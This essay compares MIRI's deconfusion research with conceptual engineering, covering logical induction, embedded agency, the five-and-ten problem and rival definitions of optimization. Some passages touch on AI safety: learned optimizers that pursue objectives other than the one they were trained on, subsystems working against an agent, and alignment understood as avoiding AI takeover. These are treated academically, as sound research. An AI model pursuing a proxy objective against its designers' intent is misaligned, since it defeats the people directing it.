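# MIRI's deconfusion research compared with conceptual engineering

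## What Soares meant by deconfusion and why MIRI pursued it

Deconfusion is research that aims to replace muddled concepts with ones people can use to think clearly. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, used it to name what the institute had been trying to do for years. Philosophers have a related practice called conceptual engineering, in which they design, evaluate and revise concepts for a purpose instead of describing the concepts people already have. Both practices rest on the idea that concepts can be faulty and that people can repair them.

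MIRI works on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems, especially ones more capable than their builders, that pursue the goals their builders intend. Its staff think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would probably cause a catastrophe if it arrived before anyone solved that problem. In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, on agent foundations, which is theoretical, mostly mathematical research into what agents and good reasoning are. Much of this work concerns embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. To outsiders it could look like an odd way to make AI safe. Even Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem to her "mostly inane".

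### The definition and its examples

Soares informally defines deconfusion as getting to the point where you can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Several MIRI staff wrote the post together, and Soares signed it as someone who endorsed all of it and had supplied many of the ideas, so the definition can fairly be treated as MIRI's. In *Deconfusion*, Demski distinguishes a narrow use of the word, for this branch of alignment research, from a broad use that covers any subject.

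The word "accidentally" matters because confused people form grammatical sentences and ask what feel like real questions. At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century theory of infinite sets clears this up. Two sets have the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight items to the head of an endless list leaves its size unchanged, because the longer list still pairs off with the old one. But subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves only a few. By twenty, Soares could think coherently about infinity, which the best mathematicians of 1700 could not. He was not a better mathematician than they were,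 but once someone has done the work of resolving a confusion, other people can use the result.

Michael Faraday's ideas passed to James Clerk Maxwell in the same way. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Maxwell read them and expressed their content in a few equations. Soares also cites Archimedes, who did useful work in what we now call calculus about two thousand years before teachers could pass it on to students.

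Soares also applies the idea to conversations about AI risk. He recalls that in 1998 these got stuck on objections such as that the economy was already superintelligent, or that nothing could be dangerously smarter than humans because humans are Turing-complete (able, given unlimited time and memory, to carry out any computation a computer can). The second objection confuses what a mind could compute eventually with what it can work out in time to matter. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip these arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares also holds that machine learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only once the people warning about it had stopped talking nonsense. This claim is harder to accept as stated, because the deep learning boom of the same years gave researchers a separate reason to worry. Soares is also judging the progress of a conversation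 he took part in, without theorems to demonstrate that progress as there are for infinity.

Deconfusion resembles the "disentanglement research" that Carrick Flynn described in 2017, which EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines as untangling ideas in an area whose core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. It differs from learning a subject, since Cantor had nobody to teach him what Soares could later learn at twenty. It also differs from solving a hard but well-posed problem. Someone who asks for the millionth digit of π knows what an answer would look like, whereas a confused person cannot yet tell what would count as one. Nor is deconfusion engineering. Soares warned that the methods MIRI was then investigating would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and he valued results for the understanding they gave.

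### Logical induction

The best worked example from MIRI's own research is a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics. Nobody has the computing power to find the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, but a sensible person asked whether it is a 7 would say that the chance is about one in ten. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts from this reaction to show what is wrong with the standard theory of probability.

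Probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign a probability of one in ten to the claim "digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π is a 7". It requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the claim about the digit. If B is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so A implies it, and P(B) must be at least P(A), which is 1. If B is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives P(B) = 0. The theory was built for coins and dice, where a reasoner can learn the outcome only by looking, and it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they believe.

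*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Later writers proposed to relax the rule until someone has proved the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime. No one knew what a satisfactory solution would look like, either. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen properties that people in the field wanted one to have, some of which provably cannot hold together. MIRI's researchers had run into a version of this conflict themselves. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the result, Soares writes that they had one simple algorithm that picked up patterns in what is provable and another that picked up statistical regularities, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits, and were surprised that the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant developed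 logical induction while trying to do both at once.

The theory treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is any betting strategy that a computer can work out in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time). The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

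This weakens an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Requiring a reasoner to avoid every Dutch book is unreasonable in mathematics, because a bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect the reasoner only against bookmakers whose strategies are quick to compute.

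To see why the probability is one in ten, let claim n be "digit 10ⁿ of π is a 7", so the digit above is the subject of claim 100. Suppose that about a tenth of these claims are true and that no quick calculation identifies which. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each claim and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, gaining an average of 10 cents per share. By waiting for old bets to settle before placing new ones, it could limit its risk while its winnings grew without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, it could profit by buying instead. Only prices that approach 10 cents prevent such gains. If there were a fast way to calculate these digits, some trader would use it, and prices would have to approach 0 for false claims and a dollar for true ones.

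Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure meets the criterion. Roughly, it combines all the traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader would not trade. They also show that the criterion alone implies ten of the other properties they wanted, including good calibration and accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs. But the guarantees concern the long run, so they do not fix the price of claim 100 on day 100 or any other particular day. The procedure is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

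The theory may also capture only part of the original puzzle. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked about analogy, which mathematicians rely on heavily when judging whether a conjecture is plausible. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replied that if two quickly generated lists of claims tend to be true together, the prices will come to reflect it. Mike Shulman answered that few of the analogies mathematicians care about can be written out as paired lists. Both replies seem right. The theory gives an exact account of some analogies, but they are a narrower range than Corfield had in mind.

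*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Both have a point: the theory says something exact about analogy, and what it covers is narrower than what Corfield had in mind."*

Soares wrote that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction and were never supposed to. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. Soares called the paper an "artifact" of that change. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rated the institute's 2016 progress in the area that includes logical uncertainty a 5, the top of its scale. The case is strong evidence that deconfusion can happen, since one can state what people lacked before and check what they had afterwards. As for its value for alignment, Soares claimed only "an interesting hint" about how real AI systems might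 reason.

### The argument for doing it now

Soares does not number the premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI much smarter than people will exert very strong optimization, pushing the world hard toward some outcomes and away from others.
2. Aiming such a system at a chosen task takes precise concepts, and more precision the stronger the system.
3. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are not precise enough.
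4. Developers can build the system without better concepts, so better ones will not arrive by default.
5. People who work on the concepts directly can supply them in time.

Soares claims that today's concepts fall short, and admits to needing care to avoid talking nonsense if pressed to explain "optimization". Soares also gives the example of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat human champions at chess and Go. Nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they get, because they reason only about a board. Some alignment difficulties begin when a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what that means. It can't require a correct picture of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world without one. Soares can't say why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as a representation of reality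 when a chessboard does not, and suspects the question itself is confused.

MIRI may have caused some of the confusion itself. In a comment on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the maximum or minimum of a function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought these two activities had little in common.

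Evolution supports the fourth premise. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory of intelligence. It also produced creatures whose goals merely correlate with what it selected for. People, for example, enjoy ice cream and use birth control whether or not this helps spread their genes. Soares fears the same could happen with gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. A system trained to score well on X might not internally pursue X.

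The last premise has the weakest support. Soares points to MIRI's past results, its staff's taste for foundational questions and the stimulus of an active field of practical AI, and he argues that such advances often come from small groups. None of this shows that the work would finish before AGI arrives, and Soares said he was quite uncertain when that would be.

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents the argument as a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft and rockets but neither calculus nor Newton's physics. One character, Alfonso, thinks people can reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and steering. Beth, whose institute shares MIRI's initials, replies that nobody can plot a course there, even for a simplified rocket. Her colleagues study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever.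 Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball problem is also exact enough for one person to show that another is wrong, whereas Alfonso's designs are too vague to refute.

The dialogue explains why someone might work on a toy problem with no intention of building the toy, but it does not show that AI research is in Beth's position. Readers side with her because they already know that calculus was the missing piece, whereas a sceptic doubts that alignment has such a piece. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that even if it does, finding it may not solve the problem, because Newtonian mechanics was far from enough to reach the Moon and many of the other problems were at least as hard.

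### The record of calculus

Soares also argues from history, but chooses only successful cases. Besides Faraday and Maxwell, the post lists Lagrange's and Hamilton's reworkings of Newton's laws, the acceptance of complex numbers, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of calculus as work that "gave rise to a rich and healthy field". Testing whether fields need clear concepts before they can flourish would also require looking at fields that flourished without them, as calculus seems to have done before Cauchy.

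In *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, Grabiner (1983) counts about 150 years between when Newton and Leibniz invented calculus and when Cauchy gave it a rigorous foundation. In that time, mathematicians solved the equations of motion for the solar system and rewrote all of mechanics in terms of calculus, using what looks like plain nonsense. To find the rate of change of x², they simplified ((x + h)² − x²)/h to 2x + h, and then let h vanish to get 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that they could not divide by h if it was zero and could not throw it away if it wasn't. No one in that century gave a fully adequate reply.

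Leonhard Euler's most famous sum shows how far one could get regardless. If a polynomial has constant term 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to its linear coefficient with the sign changed. Euler wrote sin x = 0 as an infinite series, divided by x and put u for x², which gives

1 − u/3! + u²/5! − … = 0, with roots π², 4π², 9π² and so on.

Euler treated this endless expression as if it were a polynomial and concluded that 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6, and hence that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The answer is correct, but he had no way to justify the step from polynomials to infinite series.

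So calculus was already a rich field before Cauchy. The point also applies to the rocket analogy, since the calculus needed to plot a course to the Moon is Newton's and Euler's, which Berkeley had good reason to mock. A defender can say that Newton's invention was itself deconfusion about motion, even though it left other confusions unresolved. That is reasonable, but it stretches the term so far that almost any conceptual advance would qualify.

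Some historians deny that the early calculus was confused. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) disputes the common belief that it was inconsistent, and *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) defends Leibniz's procedures as coherent and finds the logical flaws in Berkeley's arguments instead. If they are right, calculus is not an example of success built on nonsense, but Soares can no longer use Cauchy as a clear example of someone removing nonsense.

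The defender can find better replies in Grabiner's own account. Euler could check results like this one, and the functions of the time, many of them taken from physics, were well behaved enough that errors were rare. Neither safeguard applies to a machine whose first serious error might be irreversible. The old methods also reached their limits. By the late eighteenth century, Lagrange was calling higher mathematics "decadent", and leading mathematicians felt they could not go much further. On this view, theoretical foundations matter most when a lot of further work depends on them.

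Grabiner's account of where Cauchy got his tools is less favorable to MIRI. Cauchy built the new foundations out of inequalities, which mathematicians had become skilled with by doing approximations for practical ends. D'Alembert had asked how large the error would be after a given number of terms. Cauchy reversed the question and asked how many terms would bring the error below a given size. Soares allowed for something similar when he hoped for a theory of alignment "in dialog with practical AI methods", and some of MIRI's new projects involved writing software to test intuitions. Still, if Euler's generation had stopped calculating until someone explained what h was, Cauchy would have had far fewer mathematical tools for explaining it.

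## Two concepts under repair: the agent and optimization

The usual theory of rational choice treats an agent as separate from the world it observes and acts on. MIRI's researchers think that this picture fails for any real agent, and that the idea of optimization, which the theory relies on, is just as flawed.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

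Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so an accurate model of it won't fit in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, for better or worse, and the world may contain copies of her.

Researchers have a good theory of agents like Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI model describes an ideal agent that doesn't know which world it is in. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler worlds count for more. It discards programs that contradict what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But the model assumes that the agent interacts with its environment through fixed channels, is larger than that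 environment, and doesn't need to reason about itself. AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

"Embedded Agency" divides the study of embedded agents into four overlapping areas. Decision theory concerns how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is a fact about the world. Work on embedded world-models, which includes logical induction, covers how an agent can represent a world too large to fit inside it. Robust delegation is the problem of building a smarter successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it, for example when a part designed to make money proposes a plan that would make more by destroying the world.

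### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world. The world's program is trivial: an agent that takes the 5 gets 5, and an agent that takes the 10 gets 10. The agent's program runs as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".
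2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. This happens because of a statement we can call P: "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the 5. It would then get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the 10, and in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can also work this out, since it knows both programs.

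So far this is harmless, because nothing shows that P has a proof. But Löb's theorem (1955) holds that any logical system of the relevant kind that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. P is then true, since the agent gets $5 and never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The agent has made no logical error, and more thinking won't help, because acting on the conclusion makes it true.

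They admit to cheating slightly, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds will take the $10 here. But if someone makes the world's program harder to analyze without changing what it does, the shortest proof will again be a spurious one.

Switching to probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. The probability of a result given an action is P(result and action) divided by P(action), which is 0/0 for an action the agent knows it won't take. One remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, but it then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a random, one-off theft, but would never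 hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy.

The concept of choice breaks down here. On the standard account, to choose is to pick the action a with the highest f(a), where f gives the result of each action. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy has only a world that contains her. She will take one action, and if she can predict which, then asking about the others means asking about something she can prove won't happen. Readers see at once that the agent should take the $10, but they are outside the problem, and its description already separates the agent from the rest of the world. People inside such problems also manage to take the $10, and nobody can yet explain what they do that the program doesn't.

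Demski and Garrabrant would agree with a sceptic that nobody would build a machine that decides this way. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, which closes the series, they say that they are certainly not imagining future AI systems written in second-order logic, and that in most cases they do not directly link a puzzle to a particular failure. They object that people think about agency with "the wrong basic concepts", because these concepts stop working when one moves from Alexei to Emmy. Developers who used them to build powerful systems would be in a bad position. The five-and-ten problem thus plays the same role as the cannonball that Beth's colleagues study. This motive makes the work hard to judge by its consequences, since no particular accident would show that someone had needed it.

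### Cartesian frames

A later attempt, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), starts with the boundary between agent and environment. It represents an agent as a table. Each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the possible world that results. The division into rows and columns is called a "frame", and the same set of worlds can be divided in many ways. For example, the agent can be one football player, with the rest of the team as environment, or it can be the whole team.

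Garrabrant then derives control and observation, which older models took for granted. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows guarantees the fact and another rules it out. It can observe a fact if, for any two rows, it also has a row that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. Someone who must decide about an umbrella without looking outside controls whether they carry one but can't observe whether it rains. They can observe this if they also have the options "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it's sunny". Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact.

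Versions of inputs, outputs and time thus follow from the table, but someone still has to draw the boundary between agent and environment that produces it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that key quantities can change depending on which one we choose. The frames also don't explain choice, because Garrabrant assumes from the start that the agent can choose freely among the table's rows, which is what the five-and-ten problem made puzzling.

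### Three definitions of optimization

Of the three best-known proposals for the sharper concept of optimization that Soares wanted, one is based on the outcome, one on what is inside the system, and one on how the system behaves when something disturbs it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target the outcome hit. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one that happened. Then

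bits of optimization = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good).

Reaching an outcome in the top 1/1,024 of possible outcomes takes 10 bits of optimization, and reaching one in the top millionth takes about 20.

Any outcome would count as a success for someone who wanted exactly that outcome, so Yudkowsky adds a condition. We may attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what it will do, and only if no better description leaves goals out. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict it without attributing a goal to it. *Optimization* (2008) gives chess as a case that meets the condition, because someone playing against Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. Yudkowsky notes that the condition depends on what the observer knows. A mind that could model human brains mechanically might not need to attribute goals to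 people.

That is awkward for programmers, who have the code and can in principle compute everything the program will do. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) wanted a definition that someone could check against the code without running it, since one reason to define optimization is to avoid running systems that optimize.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by its internal process, a search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. They wanted to know when training, itself a search, produces a network that also searches, but for a different objective. Suppose an AI learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek red things, and if so, it will go to the wrong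 objects once the doors are blue. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for their real concern, which is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective.

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed studying the whole physical system rather than looking for an optimizer within it. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it. One example is a computer that finds √2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. A tree also qualifies, because it grows back after someone cuts it down. The tree isn't divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and Flint's definition,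 unlike the theory of dualistic agents, doesn't require that division.

### Five test cases

The table applies each definition to the same five things.

| Case | Yudkowsky's measure | Internal search | Flint's optimizing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No, given the added condition | No | No |
| Ball rolling into a valley | No, given the added condition | No | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat | No, given the added condition | No | Yes |
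| Chess program | Yes | Only if it searches | Yes, together with the board |
| Gas reaching high entropy | Close to 0 bits | No | No, or extremely weakly |

Filan credits the bottle cap example largely to Demski. Water molecules have far more places to be outside a bottle than inside it, so counting bits alone would make the cap an excellent optimizer for keeping water in. Yudkowsky's condition excludes it, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. Filan accepts this but is uneasy, since a system might optimize badly, in complicated ways, and still be easy to predict from its code. The condition does not exclude a second example, the liver. A liver is hard to describe, and its owner would earn much less without it, yet it seems wrong to say that it optimizes their bank balance. For Hubinger and colleagues, the optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching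 for a tool that would hold water in. On Flint's definition, the cap doesn't qualify because the water starts in the target states and stays there, and any that spills doesn't go back.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives the opposite kind of counterexample to the idea that a system optimizes for whatever would go worse without it. Some optimizers fail this test, for instance because a backup would do the same job if they were removed.

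The ball and the thermostat separate Flint's definition from the other two. If someone pushes the ball, it still rolls to the bottom of the valley, so Flint's definition counts the ball and valley together as an optimizing system. It is a weak one, since a cube would not roll. A robot moving the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, and Flint treats this as a difference of degree. A heated room with a thermostat returns to the set temperature from many starting points, and turning the dial changes the target. If the room could otherwise be anywhere in a 32-degree range and the thermostat keeps it within a one-degree band, that is 5 bits of optimization. But "the heater comes on when it's cold" predicts the result as well as talk of goals does, and a simple thermostat doesn't search, since it only compares the temperature with a setting.

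All three definitions include Deep Blue, which searched through moves and scored the resulting positions. Flint's definition fits if we treat the opponent's moves as disturbances. But Hubinger and colleagues would not call a neural network that played just as well without searching an optimizer, because they go by internal structure rather than behavior. Its wins would still count as optimization under Yudkowsky's measure. Whether such a network counts as an optimizer matters more than whether a ball does, because the network might be dangerous. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI wipes out humanity, it is no comfort that it was only "mechanical".

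A gas that starts in one corner of a box spreads out and stays spread out however one stirs it. Although the spread-out state resembles a target with a wide basin of attraction, nearly all arrangements of the molecules are spread out, so even someone who wanted this outcome could credit the gas with almost no bits of optimization. Flint similarly concludes that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because the high-entropy states fill almost the entire basin.

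### How small is a small target?

That answer depends on the word "small", for which Flint gives no threshold. One reader of the proposal objected that it has no criterion for the relative size of target and basin, and argued that a system that gets nearly everything into its target ought to count as a strong optimizer. Flint can reply that optimization comes in degrees, but the degree depends on how we count states. For example, suppose a program keeps setting a variable to 0. If the variable has 8 binary digits, the target is 1 state in 256. If it has 64, the target is 1 in about 18 quintillion, though the program is no more capable. Yudkowsky's count would rise from 8 bits to 64, unless the condition about better descriptions ruled the program out first. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a related doubt about what exactly "a million random tries" means.

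Physics makes the counting harder still, because the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall. If we count every arrangement of its atoms, the end states are at least as numerous as the starting ones, so a target is small only if we leave out some variables, such as waste heat. Yudkowsky accepts this, noting that setting a switch to the position that saves the world dumps some entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of heat, but that people care about the switch and not the photon. What counts as optimization then depends on which variables someone chooses, much as what counts as the agent depends on where they draw the boundary.

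Flint's definition may also exclude too much. A program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one step solves an optimization problem, but it has no intermediate guess to disturb. Another critic thought the definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The definition arguably also covers pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different precautions than AI does.

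### Newer definitions

Later writers have not settled on one of these accounts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several measures, starting with Yudkowsky's, and asks whether optimization could be measured on a single scale, as information is.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a mathematical rule with three inputs: an amount of optimizing power k, a function g that scores each state of the world, and a starting probability distribution p. The rule returns a new distribution, so any given g and p yield a family of distributions, one for each k. It must meet four conditions:

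1. When k is 0, the distribution stays as it was.
2. Raising k never lowers the expected score.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of beating any score short of the best possible approaches 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the best possible.

One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two equally likely states score 0 and 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% at k = 1 and 99.995% at k = 10.

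The definition lets Cross and colleagues prove things about AI systems whose values differ slightly from ours. In their example, an AI controls two railroad switches. It scores three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives its top score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With enough power, any optimizer that meets the conditions makes the crash almost certain. But the definition can't distinguish bottle caps from chess programs, because it takes the goal as given and offers no way to determine g or k from a physical object. The scale of k is also arbitrary. The conditions even permit a rule that always picks the best state once k exceeds 0, so k = 1 can mean a 73% or a 100% chance of reaching that state.

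*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from agency instead. Kapelko describes an agent as balancing curiosity, which draws it to situations it predicts badly, against empowerment, which measures how much its actions determine its future state. A learned optimizer is then a function close to an ideal "agentic" function, whereas Hubinger defines it by its internal search. Kapelko concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

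The definitions have not converged. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from Dovetail, Cross and colleagues' research group, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted. It counts systems like the ball in the valley as optimizers but describes agents as the more interesting kind. Filan, reviewing the bottle cap post later, knew of no definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer.

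Several definitions could coexist if each served its own purpose, as the one by Cross and colleagues does. But anyone who wants to set a powerful AI system's goal, or check what goal it already has, needs to identify that goal from the system's internals before it acts. Of the three main accounts, only the one based on internal search is designed for this, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that search is the right thing to look for.

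## How deconfusion compares with conceptual engineering

When a word such as "optimization" has several competing definitions, conceptual engineers mostly ask which would be most useful, and for what, rather than which is correct. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap developed the version of conceptual engineering closest to MIRI's deconfusion research.

### Carnap's explication

Carnap called his method explication. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. The philosopher begins by using examples to pin down which use of the old concept matters. Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. The philosopher then gives explicit rules for using the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

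- **Similarity:** the new concept can take the old one's place in the uses that matter.
- **Exactness:** it has clear rules of use and fits into an orderly system of concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** its definition, and the laws that use it, are simple. Carnap treated this mainly as a tiebreaker.

A replacement concept can be similar to the original and still differ from it greatly. Brun (2015) recounts in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Biologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, but fishmongers can keep using the everyday concept.

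The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes Carnap's treatment of confirmation, which looks a lot like deconfusion. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and two principles about confirmation sound obvious. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable, and evidence that supports a claim also supports whatever follows from it.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of rain today was one in four and the chance that the Moon is made of cheese is one in a million. If it rains, the probability of "it is raining and the Moon is made of cheese" rises from one in four million to one in a million, so the rain supports that claim. But the claim implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so the rain supports that too. In 1945 Carl Hempel observed that plausible principles about confirmation can in this way make every statement confirm every other.

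Carnap answered that "confirms" covers two concepts. Evidence E *incrementally* confirms a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). It *absolutely* confirms H if P(H given E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9. The principle about raising probability describes incremental confirmation. The principle about consequences holds only for absolute confirmation, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. Rain leaves the probability that the Moon is made of cheese at one in a million, so rain doesn't confirm that hypothesis in either sense.

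Both new concepts do well on Carnap's criteria. They are exact and no more complicated than conditional probability. Familiar patterns of scientific inference follow from them, and they connect confirmation to statistics. Carnap himself confused the two in parts of his book's first edition, which is a good example of what Soares meant by talking nonsense "accidentally".

### Haslanger, Chalmers and Cappelen

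Sally Haslanger extended the approach to political purposes. In what she calls ameliorative analysis, she asks what our concepts of gender and race should be, given aims such as social justice, and she proposes defining "woman" in terms of oppression. A concept could be clear and still need replacing on these grounds, so conceptual engineering, unlike deconfusion, doesn't have to start from a confusion.

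*What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers 2020) defines conceptual engineering broadly, as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. To implement a concept is to use it and get others to use it. Chalmers argues that the field should include making new concepts as well as repairing old ones, just as bridge engineering includes building new bridges. One of his examples of a new concept is Paul Grice's "implicature", roughly what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Not everyone defines conceptual engineering this way, and the *Introduction to the Special Issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (2025) still gives several definitions.

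Herman Cappelen gives a general argument for conceptual engineering in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's collection *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020). Any word could have had many slightly different meanings. It would be a remarkable coincidence if its current meaning were the best, so philosophers should look for better ones. But Cappelen thinks we have very little control over what words mean. Meanings depend on how people introduced a word long ago, how it passed from speaker to speaker, and patterns of use too complex for anyone to grasp. He compares arguing for a better meaning to arguing about crime in Baltimore, which is worth doing but unlikely to have much effect.

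Chalmers is more hopeful. He thinks changing how people use a word is usually enough, whatever philosophers say about its meaning. He also thinks such change is hard but possible, especially with technical terms in small communities.

The history of the phrase "AI alignment" supports Cappelen, because the small community that introduced it could not keep its meaning fixed for a decade. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to work from around 2016 by researchers, some of them at MIRI, who feared that advanced AI would escape human control. Others then took it up, and Jha and colleagues now distinguish three concepts that share the name. On the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. On the second, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful social trends, such as the spread of misinformation. Only the third, which they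 call takeover avoidance, keeps the original concern.

### Shimi's account of deconfusion

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compared deconfusion with conceptual engineering. Shimi describes deconfusion as clearing up a confusion by explaining its subject in terms of better-understood ideas, always with an application in mind. The application can be anything, even curiosity, but it determines which version of a concept is worth having. Signs of confusion include contradicting oneself from one day to the next, never finding the point a disagreement depends on, and sliding between two meanings of a word without noticing, as people did with "confirms".

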